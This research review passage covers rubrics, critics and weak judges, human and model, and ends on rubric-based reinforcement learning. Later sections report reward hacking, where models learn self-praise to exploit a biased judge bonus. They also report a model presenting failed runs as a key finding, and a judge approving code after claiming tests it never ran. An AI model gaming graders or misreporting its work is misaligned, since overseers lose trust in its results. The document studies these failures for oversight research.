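*Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016) varied both the critic's ability and the rubric, unlike Wu and Schunn's study of classroom reviewers. Fifteen students on a design course each submitted a weather dashboard, a screen showing a city's forecast. The researchers hired 36 people online to criticise the dashboards. The 12 who had a design degree and had worked as designers counted as experts, and the other 24 as novices.

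The researchers randomly assigned critics to work with or without a rubric. Critics with the rubric began each critique by choosing one of eight design principles, such as the need for a clear visual hierarchy, or "Other". They could then mark part of the dashboard and add a comment. Critics without the rubric could only mark and comment. Each dashboard received about 41 critiques, and the student who had designed it rated how helpful each critique was from 1 to 10.

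The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for the students' course grades and the critics' vocabulary, with 95% intervals.

| | Without rubric | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.76 (5.25 to 6.27) | 6.69 (6.20 to 7.12) | 0.93 |
| Experts | 6.79 (6.10 to 7.49) | 7.00 (6.31 to 7.70) | 0.21 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that novices with a rubric can give feedback nearly as helpful as experts' feedback. The rubric raised novices' ratings, although the interval for that gain nearly reaches zero (0.02 to 1.81). Novices gained 0.72 points more than experts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). The reported test implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 2.0 for this difference, so the rubric may have removed most of the novices' disadvantage or may have helped both groups equally.

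Novices with the rubric scored only 0.17 points below experts without it, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.93 to 1.28. The experts could have been better by a full point, about as much as the rubric added for novices. An organiser who could accept a loss of half a point cannot tell from this study whether the loss would be that small.

The experts also differed from the novices in pay. Eleven of the 12 came from oDesk, a marketplace for freelancers, and earned $30 for criticising eight dashboards. All but one of the novices came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, and earned $3 for four. Per dashboard, the freelancers earned five times as much and wrote about twice as many critiques. If the novices did worse partly because they put in less effort, the rubric may have made up for low effort rather than a lack of knowledge.

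Students may have given high ratings to comments that told them how to get a better mark, because the course instructors wrote the rubric and based it closely on the one they used for grading. Nobody measured whether the dashboards improved, because the students were also getting advice from classmates and instructors. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that perceived helpfulness may differ from actual helpfulness. The two did seem to differ in the CrowdCrit poster contest, which used the same software.

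### What the rubric changed in the critiques

Yuan and colleagues used software to compare the language of critiques written with and without the rubric. Critiques written with the rubric used more specific words and had a more positive and emotional tone. About 66% of their sentences made a suggestion or explored a possibility, compared with 38% without the rubric. Their sentences were longer, averaging 22.4 words versus 13.9. Critics who wrote this way also got higher ratings, and Yuan and colleagues infer that rubrics help by improving the style of feedback.

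However, some of that style may come from the instructors. When a critic chose a principle, the student saw the instructors' description of it, followed by the critic's own comment. One novice critique that earned a 10 began with a sentence the novice had picked from a menu, saying that type and colour should complement each other and create a consistent theme for the city. The paper does not report removing these descriptions before the language analysis.

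Including the eight descriptions would affect some measures more than others. Six of them tell the designer what to do or what the design should do, so they could raise the share of suggestions even if the critics wrote exactly as before. They can't easily explain the longer sentences, because their longest sentence has 19 words. Adding them could not produce an average of 22.4 words unless the software joined them to the critics' comments. The word-length results can't be used here because the paper states that the rubric led to longer words but reports averages of 8.2 letters with it and 12.1 without.

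The descriptions may have raised the ratings too, and made it easy for students to tell which critiques came from the rubric. They did not guarantee a good rating, since the same description opened a novice critique rated 3 and an expert critique rated 8. A repeat of the experiment could show some students only the critics' own comments, and others only the descriptions. If the descriptions alone scored nearly as well as the full critiques, the novices would add little.

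Novices with the rubric still justified their critiques less well than experts without it. Yuan and colleagues examined the critiques rated 9 or 10, of which 37 came from experts and 15 from novices. About half of the expert critiques had a strong justification, compared with about 20% of the novice ones. One expert suggested replacing the label "3 weeks" with actual dates, because users would then have less to work out. A novice wanted a darker grid for "a more natural and polished look" but didn't explain why a darker grid would look better.

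Twenty per cent of 15 is only three critiques, and Yuan and colleagues call the comparison informal, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. But all 52 critiques had earned almost the same rating. Students gave critiques top marks whether their reasons were strong or weak, so the ratings were a poor measure of what the experts seem to have added. An overseer trained to earn such ratings would have little incentive to learn to give good reasons.

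### Surface and meaning-changing revisions

Studies of revision avoid relying on ratings by looking at what the author changed. Many use a classification that Faigley and Witte published in 1981, which Yamashita, Nakajima and colleagues (2014), in *Peer evaluation and types of revisions in EFL writing*, set out in detail. A surface change adds and removes no information. A meaning-changing revision does one or the other. Each has two kinds, shown here with examples from the bank essay:

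| Revision | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Formal: corrects spelling, tense or punctuation | "Bank's failed" becomes "Banks failed" |
| Surface | Meaning-preserving: says the same thing in other words | "Many banks failed" becomes "A great number of banks collapsed" |
| Meaning-changing | Microstructure: leaves a summary of the essay the same | The author adds the number of failures in 1931 |
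| Meaning-changing | Macrostructure: alters a summary of the essay | The author blames farm loans instead of small size |

According to Yamashita and colleagues, Faigley and Witte found that 12% of inexperienced writers' revisions changed the meaning, compared with 34% of expert adults' revisions. Yamashita and colleagues wanted to know whether criteria about content would lead students to make more revisions that changed the meaning. They had 47 Japanese university students write short essays in English, rate three classmates' essays, and then revise their own. Each student did this twice, once with a rating sheet that covered content and organisation and once with a sheet that covered vocabulary, grammar and punctuation. The two classes used the sheets in opposite orders.

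Most revisions were surface changes, whichever rating sheet was used. Across the two classes, 34% of revisions changed the meaning after ratings on content, compared with 41% after ratings on language. The content criteria did not produce the expected increase in changes to meaning, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. But the feedback was weak. The sheets asked for scores from 1 to 5, so a writer might learn that the conclusion had earned a 3 without learning what was wrong with it. The average scores were also high, around 4, and writers had only 20 minutes to revise in a second language.

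*Peer review as a strategy for improving students' writing process* (Baker, 2016) reported a very different result with written comments and more time. Ninety-one sociology students in the United States drafted a term paper about four weeks before it was due, and each received a review from one classmate. The review form covered every required section of the paper and asked for a weakness and a way to fix it. About 82% of the comments called for changes in meaning, and 79% of the sentences students revised changed in meaning.

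This probably overstates how much students rethought their papers. Most of the drafts were incomplete, Baker counted every new sentence as a change in meaning, and most of the new text came at the end, so a student who simply finished the paper would score very well. Together, the two studies suggest that students can make substantial revisions and that time and specific comments matter more than the topics on a rating sheet. But neither study had a group that revised without feedback, so they can't establish which changes the feedback caused.

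A change in meaning may also make the work worse, or just different. Yamashita and colleagues print a student's essay that first argued that mobile phones had harmed communication and, after revision, that they were vital to everyday life. This counts as a major revision under the classification, but that doesn't show that the second essay was better.

*Reading, receiving, revising* (Finkenstaedt-Quinn, Watts and Shultz, 2024) followed six organic chemistry students who had to explain which of two mechanisms, A or B, a reaction was more likely to follow. One student, called Joel in the study, misunderstood the question and chose B as the mechanism that would better produce the desired product, rather than the one the reaction was more likely to follow. None of Joel's reviewers noticed the mistake. Two agreed with the reasoning, and one changed their own mind because of it. Joel clarified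 a few sentences but kept the mistake.

Another student, Lavie, had also chosen B, assuming the reaction was irreversible. Two reviewers argued for A, and a third asked why the reaction was irreversible. Lavie switched to A, arguing that the reaction was reversible and that A had fewer intermediate steps and a lower overall energy barrier. A critique should produce this kind of revision, because Lavie changed both the conclusion and the assumption behind it.

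But a third student, Seanan, switched from A to B, although two of Seanan's three reviewers had agreed with A. Finkenstaedt-Quinn and colleagues classify Seanan as more actively engaged than Lavie because they were studying how students used the review process, not whether their chemistry was right. Lavie and Seanan can't both have moved to the better answer. Counting revisions that change meaning can therefore show that a critique led only to polishing, but someone still has to judge whether the larger changes were improvements.

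### Whether model judges reward length and style

Language models often judge text written by other language models. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles about science and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which a judge chose a winner, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57% and the average difference in length fell to about one word.

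Longer summaries can hold more information, so some of the original preference may have been reasonable. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on pairs of equally good answers. In some pairs, the answers had the same content but one used formatting such as headings and bullet points. In others, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one.

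| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred formatted ones, so controlling for length would not have corrected its formatting bias. These models are no longer current, and newer judges may have different biases, but anyone using a judge can repeat the test with little effort.

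Rubrics may reduce such biases. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had newer models answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade the answers, mostly against official rubrics. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote more than twice as much as GPT-5.6 Luna, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Among answers to the same question, longer ones still tended to score higher. Lin attributes this to longer answers covering more of what the question required, and concludes that there is no evidence the graders preferred length itself.

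That conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm, because no person graded the answers. If Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse, a bonus for length could have evened out the averages. Lin also found that the judges relied mostly on the official answers rather than the criteria. When Lin removed the criteria from 12 of the questions but kept any official answers, the judges agreed with one another as well as before (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without the official answers, agreement fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7 points out of 100. Judges gave the six sets of essays nearly identical scores whatever guidance they had, so the study gives little reason to trust their scores on something like the bank essay.

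Specific checks can partly replace an official answer. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges without a rubric passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of reports with a missing finding. With two hand-written checks, judges caught 52% of flawed reports, and with six they caught all of them while still passing 96% of correct ones. Judges using a model-written checklist failed nearly every correct report. The main reason was that the checklist required content the task did not, so revising a correct report to satisfy it would have added padding.

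A rubric can also leave the original bias in place. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), judges compared a good, concise answer with a worse one that was longer or had more formatting. Length and formatting still distorted judgements based on rubrics, though less so when the rubrics came from a method that compared alternative responses. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that rubrics made judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on samples the researchers had manipulated. Judges also tended to give similar scores on every criterion even when the work was weaker on some, as Rezaei and Lovorn's human raters may have done.

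Rubrics also introduce new surface biases. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that scores can depend on the order of the criteria and the labels on the scale. Some designers try to prevent the older biases by instructing the judge. For example, the judge's prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbids rewarding length, headings, confident wording or polish by themselves.

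On this evidence, a rubric limits the reward for appearance when it gives the judge something definite to compare with the work, such as an official answer or a required finding. General criteria such as clarity and completeness leave more room to reward headings and length. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* describes even worse criteria, which the work can meet just by mentioning a term, even if it uses the term incorrectly.

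### Checks that an experimenter can add

The most direct check is to have an expert compare the first draft with the revision without knowing which is which. The expert should not see the rubric or the critique either, because both draw attention to what the author changed. Someone should first put both drafts in the same plain format and remove phrases that reveal the revision, such as "as the reviewer noted". Polish can sway experts too, so writing down each draft's main claim and best evidence before choosing helps.

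If a model does some of this rating, it should see each pair in both orders and be allowed to call a tie. When Zarei and colleagues forced model judges to choose between summaries of similar length, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 44% to 65% when judges could call a tie and had to reflect on each criterion before deciding. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the study did not compare them with human verdicts.

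An experimenter can also measure qualities that the overseer's criteria leave out. An expert might write 12 criteria for the essay, give the overseer and author a random six, and keep the rest hidden. If revision raises the share of visible criteria met by 30 percentage points but the share of hidden ones by only three, it has mostly just satisfied the visible criteria. If the hidden share rises by 20 points, the essays have improved more generally, and if it falls, the author has sacrificed other qualities to satisfy the visible criteria. The split should differ from essay to essay so that the easiest criteria don't all end up on one side. Overlapping criteria should stay on the same side, because otherwise an author who meets a visible one will also meet its hidden counterpart.

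Length needs separate treatment, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes two approaches. One removes the effect of length statistically, and the other compares only texts of matched length. A simple version of the statistical approach fits this equation to a judge's choices:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × L

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the revision, and L is how much longer the revision is than the first draft, in hundreds of words. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. A revision that adds 100 words then wins 73% of the time, but one of the same length as the draft wins only 55%, so most of the apparent improvement is associated with length.

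The adjustment can be unfair, because an author may need another 100 words to add a missing comparison. Setting the same word limit for every condition before the author revises is better, because each new sentence then has to replace a less useful one. Asking a model for a word count isn't enough. In Zarei and colleagues' study, between 7% and 60% of first attempts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. The researchers had a program count the words and return each summary until it fitted. Enforcing the limit matters more for a model trained against a rubric, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* links criteria that require certain content with longer answers.

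Objective outcomes give the best protection against mistaking better appearance for better substance, because they don't depend on anyone's impression of the work. An experimenter might run a program on tests its author has not seen, or time how quickly people can learn from a weather dashboard whether it will rain tomorrow. An essay has no such obvious outcome, but the experimenter can test whether readers can use what it taught them. These measures are narrow. A dashboard that people read quickly could still leave out a storm warning, so outcome measures work best alongside the expert's rating.

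### Two revisions of the bank essay

Suppose the essay is about a single state with 120 banks, of which 36 failed. All the figures here are invented. The first draft includes this passage:

> Banks failed because they were small. Of the 36 that closed, 30 were small.

The draft meets four of the six items on the student's rubric. It fails the two that require the essay to name a rival explanation, with a historian who holds it, and to give a fact that counts against it. The student reports this, and one author responds with a new version and a suitable citation:

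> Banks failed mainly because they were small. Of the 36 that closed, 30 were small. Some historians instead blame panicking depositors, but banks also failed in the 1920s, when there was no national panic.

This version meets all six items and sounds more scholarly, but the argument is no better. A historian who blames panics for the failures of the 1930s can accept that banks failed for other reasons in the 1920s. 100 of the state's 120 banks were small, so about 30 of the 36 failures would have been small banks even if size had made no difference.

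Another author takes the same critique as a reason to test the claim:

Small and large banks failed at the same rate (30 of 100 and 6 of 20). Lending to farmers mattered more than size. Of the 40 banks that lent mainly to farmers, 24 failed, compared with 12 of the other 80.

This version meets only five items, because it rejects an explanation without citing a historian who holds it. The student would score it below the padded version. Other measures give a different result:

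| | Padded version | Tested version |
|---|---|---|
| Items met on the student's rubric | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Words added to the passage | 20 | 25 |
| Largest change | Adds information but keeps the same conclusion | Replaces the conclusion |
| Hidden criterion: compares failure rates | Not met | Met |
| Readers who correctly pick which of two banks failed | 50% | 74% |

For the last row, the experimenter describes the size and lending of two of the state's banks, one that failed and one that survived, and asks readers which one failed. Readers of the padded version choose the smaller bank and are right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Readers of the tested version choose the bank that lent to farmers, or guess if both or neither did, and are right about three-quarters of the time.

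The hidden criterion and the readers' choices distinguish the tested version from the padded one, and an expert who checked the argument would probably prefer the tested version too. Length doesn't distinguish them, because both add almost the same number of words, and neither does a count of meaning-changing revisions, because both add information. The tested version still doesn't prove that farm loans caused the failures, since banks that lent to farmers may have differed in other ways. Unlike the padded version, though, it offers evidence that would have looked different if its claim were false.

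## Letting a weaker overseer accept or reject the result

Suppose the first-year student also decides whether the tested version of the bank essay is good enough to use. When the student only gave advice, the author could ignore a mistaken comment, but nobody checks the student's final decision. If the student wrongly rejects the essay, sound work is lost, and if the student wrongly accepts it, the error reaches readers.

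A verdict also has to cover the whole essay. An adviser who finds one wrong figure is useful even if they miss four others, but a judge fails if they miss the one error that invalidates the argument. A critic who knows more about banking can help the student, who must then decide whether to believe the critic.

### Earlier experiments with strong critics

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this with people as the judges. They trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code, mostly using programs in which paid contractors had hidden subtle bugs. Contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On their own, they caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than CriticGPT, but CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments,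 and often deleted some of them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. People who could not find most of the bugs themselves could still help by rejecting false reports.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges. In a debate, two strong models argued for opposing answers, while in a consultancy, one strong model argued for a single answer. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant an answer at random. Consultancy was easy to beat in that setup because half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer. Debate also led to better verdicts than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results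 of that comparison were mixed.

### Five strong authors and five weaker judges

Elasky and colleagues made a fairer comparison. A strong model wrote an answer, and a second copy of the same model acted as critic and chose whether to agree with it. Both then argued their positions to a weaker judge, which approved or rejected the answer. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic. The judge could see the full problem and the answer in both conditions.

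The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each class of answer, right or wrong:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

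Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of a judge's F1 scores for wrong answers and right answers. Each F1 score is 2a / (2a + b + c). For wrong answers, a is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, b is the number of right answers it rejects, and c is the number of wrong answers it approves. For right answers, a is the number of right answers it approves, and b and c are swapped. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero. A judge that approves 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.81.

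The table gives the gain from adding the critic, in hundredths of macro-F1, with 95% intervals.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (author, judge) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
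| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Three judges gained a lot and two gained almost nothing. The critic's first message produced nearly all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the three successful judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Reading more text alone did not explain the benefit. On the programming problems, a second author defending a separate answer did not reliably help the judge, and it made Qwen3-4B worse.

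The first gain in the table is partly an effect of the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the author's defence and build its own test of the code. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, its score without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while its score with a critic hardly changed, so the gain fell to 7.3. The simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the model began to write its verdicts in a broken format. Instructions to be sceptical are therefore worth testing on each judge before use.

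For someone deciding whether to accept work, the remaining errors matter more than the improvement. About 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong. Among the programs the judge approved, about 19% were wrong when it heard only the author, and about 11% were still wrong when it also heard the critic.

Whether the critic helped Opus 4.5 depends on the baseline. Judging the puzzles from the answer alone, Opus 4.5 approved a wrong answer in 16% of cases and rejected a right one in 21%. Adding the author's defence almost eliminated wrongful rejections but raised wrongful approvals to 28%. Adding the critic as well lowered wrongful approvals to 18.5%, much better than with the defence alone but still slightly worse than with neither. If wrongful approvals are the main danger, this judge would have done best with only the answer.

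### Why two judges gained nothing

All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage can't explain why only three judges benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the three successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. The critic classified answers more accurately than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

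The table shows how often the critic and the judge were wrong, as a share of all answers. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking, first without a critic and then with one.

| Judge | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, answer alone | Judge's errors, with critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11% | 22% | 12% | 99% → 98% |
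| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 24% | 8% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22% | 37% | 19% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20% | 17% | 17% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 25% | 22% | 67% → 53% |

The critic for gpt-oss-20B was wrong more often than gpt-oss-20B itself, and the critic for Qwen3-4B was barely better than Qwen3-4B. Both judges also checked much less when a critic was present, and the drop was steeper when they saw only the critic's first message (from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B). Claude Opus classified the judges' checking from samples of 51 to 89 transcripts, and no person has verified its labels, but a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error.

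*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same study, summarises the result as a capability threshold: debate helps once the judge is capable enough to check what the critic says. This is plausible, since Qwen3-4B was the smallest judge and reasoned worst. But gpt-oss-20B fits the idea poorly. Judging from the answer alone, it had a macro-F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for Qwen3.5-35B, which gained 14 points from its critic. The comparison is rough because the two judged different authors' programs. Perhaps the critic didn't help gpt-oss-20B because it was less accurate than the judge.

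We can't tell from these five pairs which condition matters more, because both held in three and both failed in two. Giving gpt-oss-20B critiques from a much better critic would help separate their effects. If the model still didn't check and still didn't improve, a threshold would be the better explanation.

The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. The gain from adding a critic was 14.0 when Qwen3.5-35B judged the debates, but only 3.3 when Qwen3.5-122B judged the same debates. The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic, but no better with one.

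The table also shows that the three successful judges were about as accurate as their critics, so an organiser could have used the critic's verdict instead of the judge's with little loss of accuracy. A judge that checks the critic is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, which the experiment did not test. On the programming problems, the critic was told that it could win by agreeing with a correct answer, which gave it good reason to be accurate. A critic that is a copy of the author might behave very differently if both were trying to get a bad answer accepted.

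### A tree and a zero

Two of the programming debates show what checking involves. In one, the task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of n connected points, whose "subtree sizes" add up to a given number s. A point's subtree size counts the point itself and everything that branches off below it. The total is smallest, at 2n − 1, when every other point hangs directly from the top one. The author's program set the minimum at n, so it would try to build some trees that cannot exist.

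Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, made a table of ticks, and approved the program. After a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and correctly rejected the program.

In the other debate, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that printed 4 when n was 0, although the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out this case but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote a table that listed a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not have, and an output of 1. It then dismissed the objection and approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

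Both critics made an objection that a careful beginner could test in minutes. The second judge wrote what looked like a test without running one, so an organiser can't rely on a worked check in the transcript. One way to find judges who do this is to give them some objections known to be true and others known to be false, and see whether their verdicts differ.

### Narrow claims and overall verdicts

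Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps by turning a hard overall judgement into a smaller claim that the judge can check. Good criteria do this in advance. In the bank essay, the student could not have judged whether "banks failed because they were small" was a sound argument. But if a stronger critic points out how many of the state's banks were small to begin with, the student can look up the number and do the arithmetic. If the critic writes instead that historians no longer take the size explanation seriously, the student can only decide whether to trust the critic.

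Narrow claims are better suited to rejecting work than to accepting it. One confirmed failure is enough to reject a program, but a program can pass any number of checks and still be wrong. A judge who approves whatever survives the critic's objections relies on the critic to have raised the right ones. The critics in the three successful pairs endorsed between about a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. When they did, they had usually accepted the author's framing of the problem and checked the answer within it. Separate criteria can partly correct for this by requiring checks that neither the author nor the critic chose.

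But the criteria must have one clear reading. Elasky and colleagues used a largely automated process to review BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and flagged problems in 646 of them. The most common problem was a description with more than one reasonable interpretation. One task asked for a series of values covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten values, but the official test expected nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so the judge's approval counted as an error. A critic can also exploit such a task by truthfully predicting that a reasonable answer will fail the test.

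The researchers left out mathematics problems marked only on the final answer because, in pilot debates, models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense. A judge who spotted the bad step and rejected the solution would have been marked wrong. They propose testing mathematics graded with a rubric next, because each rubric item would be a claim about a specific part of the working. Their published experiments did not use rubrics, so they support only by analogy the idea that criteria help weak judges. The researchers also measured verdicts on finished answers and did not train any model on those verdicts.

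### Rejecting work for the right reason

A judge can also reject a wrong answer without knowing what is wrong with it. In the review of Qwen3-4B's verdicts, 30% to 75% of its correct rejections, depending on the format, counted as lucky because the judge had not done the work to justify them. A score based only on verdicts counts these as full successes, although such luck is unlikely to carry over to harder work.

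Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide material for telling the two apart. Their five datasets contain long solutions that experts have either approved or marked with specific errors:

| Dataset | Subject | Usable samples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics and related theorems | 190 |
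| Python650 | Arguments about whether programs are correct | 1,266 |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | 372, with about 4,000 labelled sentences |

For most of the material, researchers can score the judge on whether it correctly calls a solution sound or flawed and, if the solution is flawed, whether it finds the error that the expert found. A much higher score on the first measure would show that the judge can tell that a solution is flawed without being able to locate the error, much like the models in Saunders and colleagues' early experiments.

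Python650 includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but give the wrong reason. These are especially useful for testing whether a judge checks its critic, because a judge that only compares conclusions will accept them, while one that traces the code should object. Researchers could also use them to test whether a rubric helps a weak judge find the real error or only makes it more willing to reject.

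The datasets have limits. A Claude model decides whether the judge's explanation matches the expert's, and in the science and mathematics sets it checks only for the first error. Experts or models wrote many of the flaws on purpose, so these flaws may be easier or harder to notice than a strong author's own mistakes. Recchia and colleagues found that performance varied enough between models for those that did poorly on a dataset to serve as the weak judge. But they tested models from 2024 and 2025, so anyone using the datasets now would have to choose new models.

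### Acceptance by hand

The research group Epoch AI gave recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results against the rubric it uses for staff. In the October 2026 round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this a failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met mostly the easier items.

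One of the failures would be a good test for a weak overseer. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An overseer given the criterion "the report states a key finding" would mark it as met. An overseer asked whether every run had returned an answer would have found the mistake without knowing anything about AI research, but only if someone had thought to include that question.

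In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores, produced work that met the staff standard.

Another problem with using a model as the grader is that models tend to prefer their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could make it worse. This preference is a reason to be wary of using a copy of the model that wrote the output as its critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, even if the judge is a different model.

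Grading every output by hand would make the weaker overseer unnecessary, but an expert can grade a random sample of the outputs the overseer accepted. Wrongful approvals are otherwise hard to notice because nobody checks accepted work again. If 11% of accepted outputs were wrong, as in the Qwen3.5 pair, a random sample of 50 would include at least one wrong output more than 99% of the time.

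## Using criteria scores as a training signal

A developer can also use an overseer's verdicts to train the model that wrote the outputs. Jin and colleagues trained a model on written critiques, but most developers who train with rubrics use only the scores. The model being trained then learns from the overseer's wrong verdicts as well as its correct ones.

### How the training works

Rubric-based reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

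1. The model writes several answers to each question, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. A program combines these decisions into one score, usually a weighted average.
4. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Most recent experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

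advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four versions of the bank essay score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write essays like the first version and less likely to write essays like the last. The prompt usually contains the question without the rubric, so the model learns by trial and error what the judge rewards.

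If all the answers to a question get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one late stage of training, all eight answers earned full marks on 41% of questions. When scores are nearly tied, a small judging error can have a large effect. If three essays score 0.90 and a fourth scores 0.94 because the judge wrongly ticked a minor item, the fourth essay's advantage is +1.7, the same as if it had earned a much higher score.

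### Why small errors grow

When criteria scores are used for training, a wrongly ticked item affects more than the essay under review, because it makes the model more likely to write essays that earn the same undeserved tick.

Training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). Suppose one essay in 100 contains an empty reference to historians who disagree, and the judge wrongly scores those essays 0.2 higher. If the essays otherwise score the same and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of an essay containing the empty reference by about 55, so 36% of essays contain it. If β is 0.02, more than 99% do.

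Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving a judge known biases. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight runs, a small model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Few real biases are likely to be worth as much as 0.5, but the model also exploited a bonus of 0.3.

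### Errors among the best answers

Over-optimisation means raising a measured score until it stops tracking the quality it was meant to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that it comes mainly from errors in ranking the best answers. They rank the untrained model's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that the judge's scores are spread over the same range. If q(u) is the true quality of answers to which the judge gives a score of u, the trained model's average quality is:

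average quality = ∫₀¹ q(u)e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

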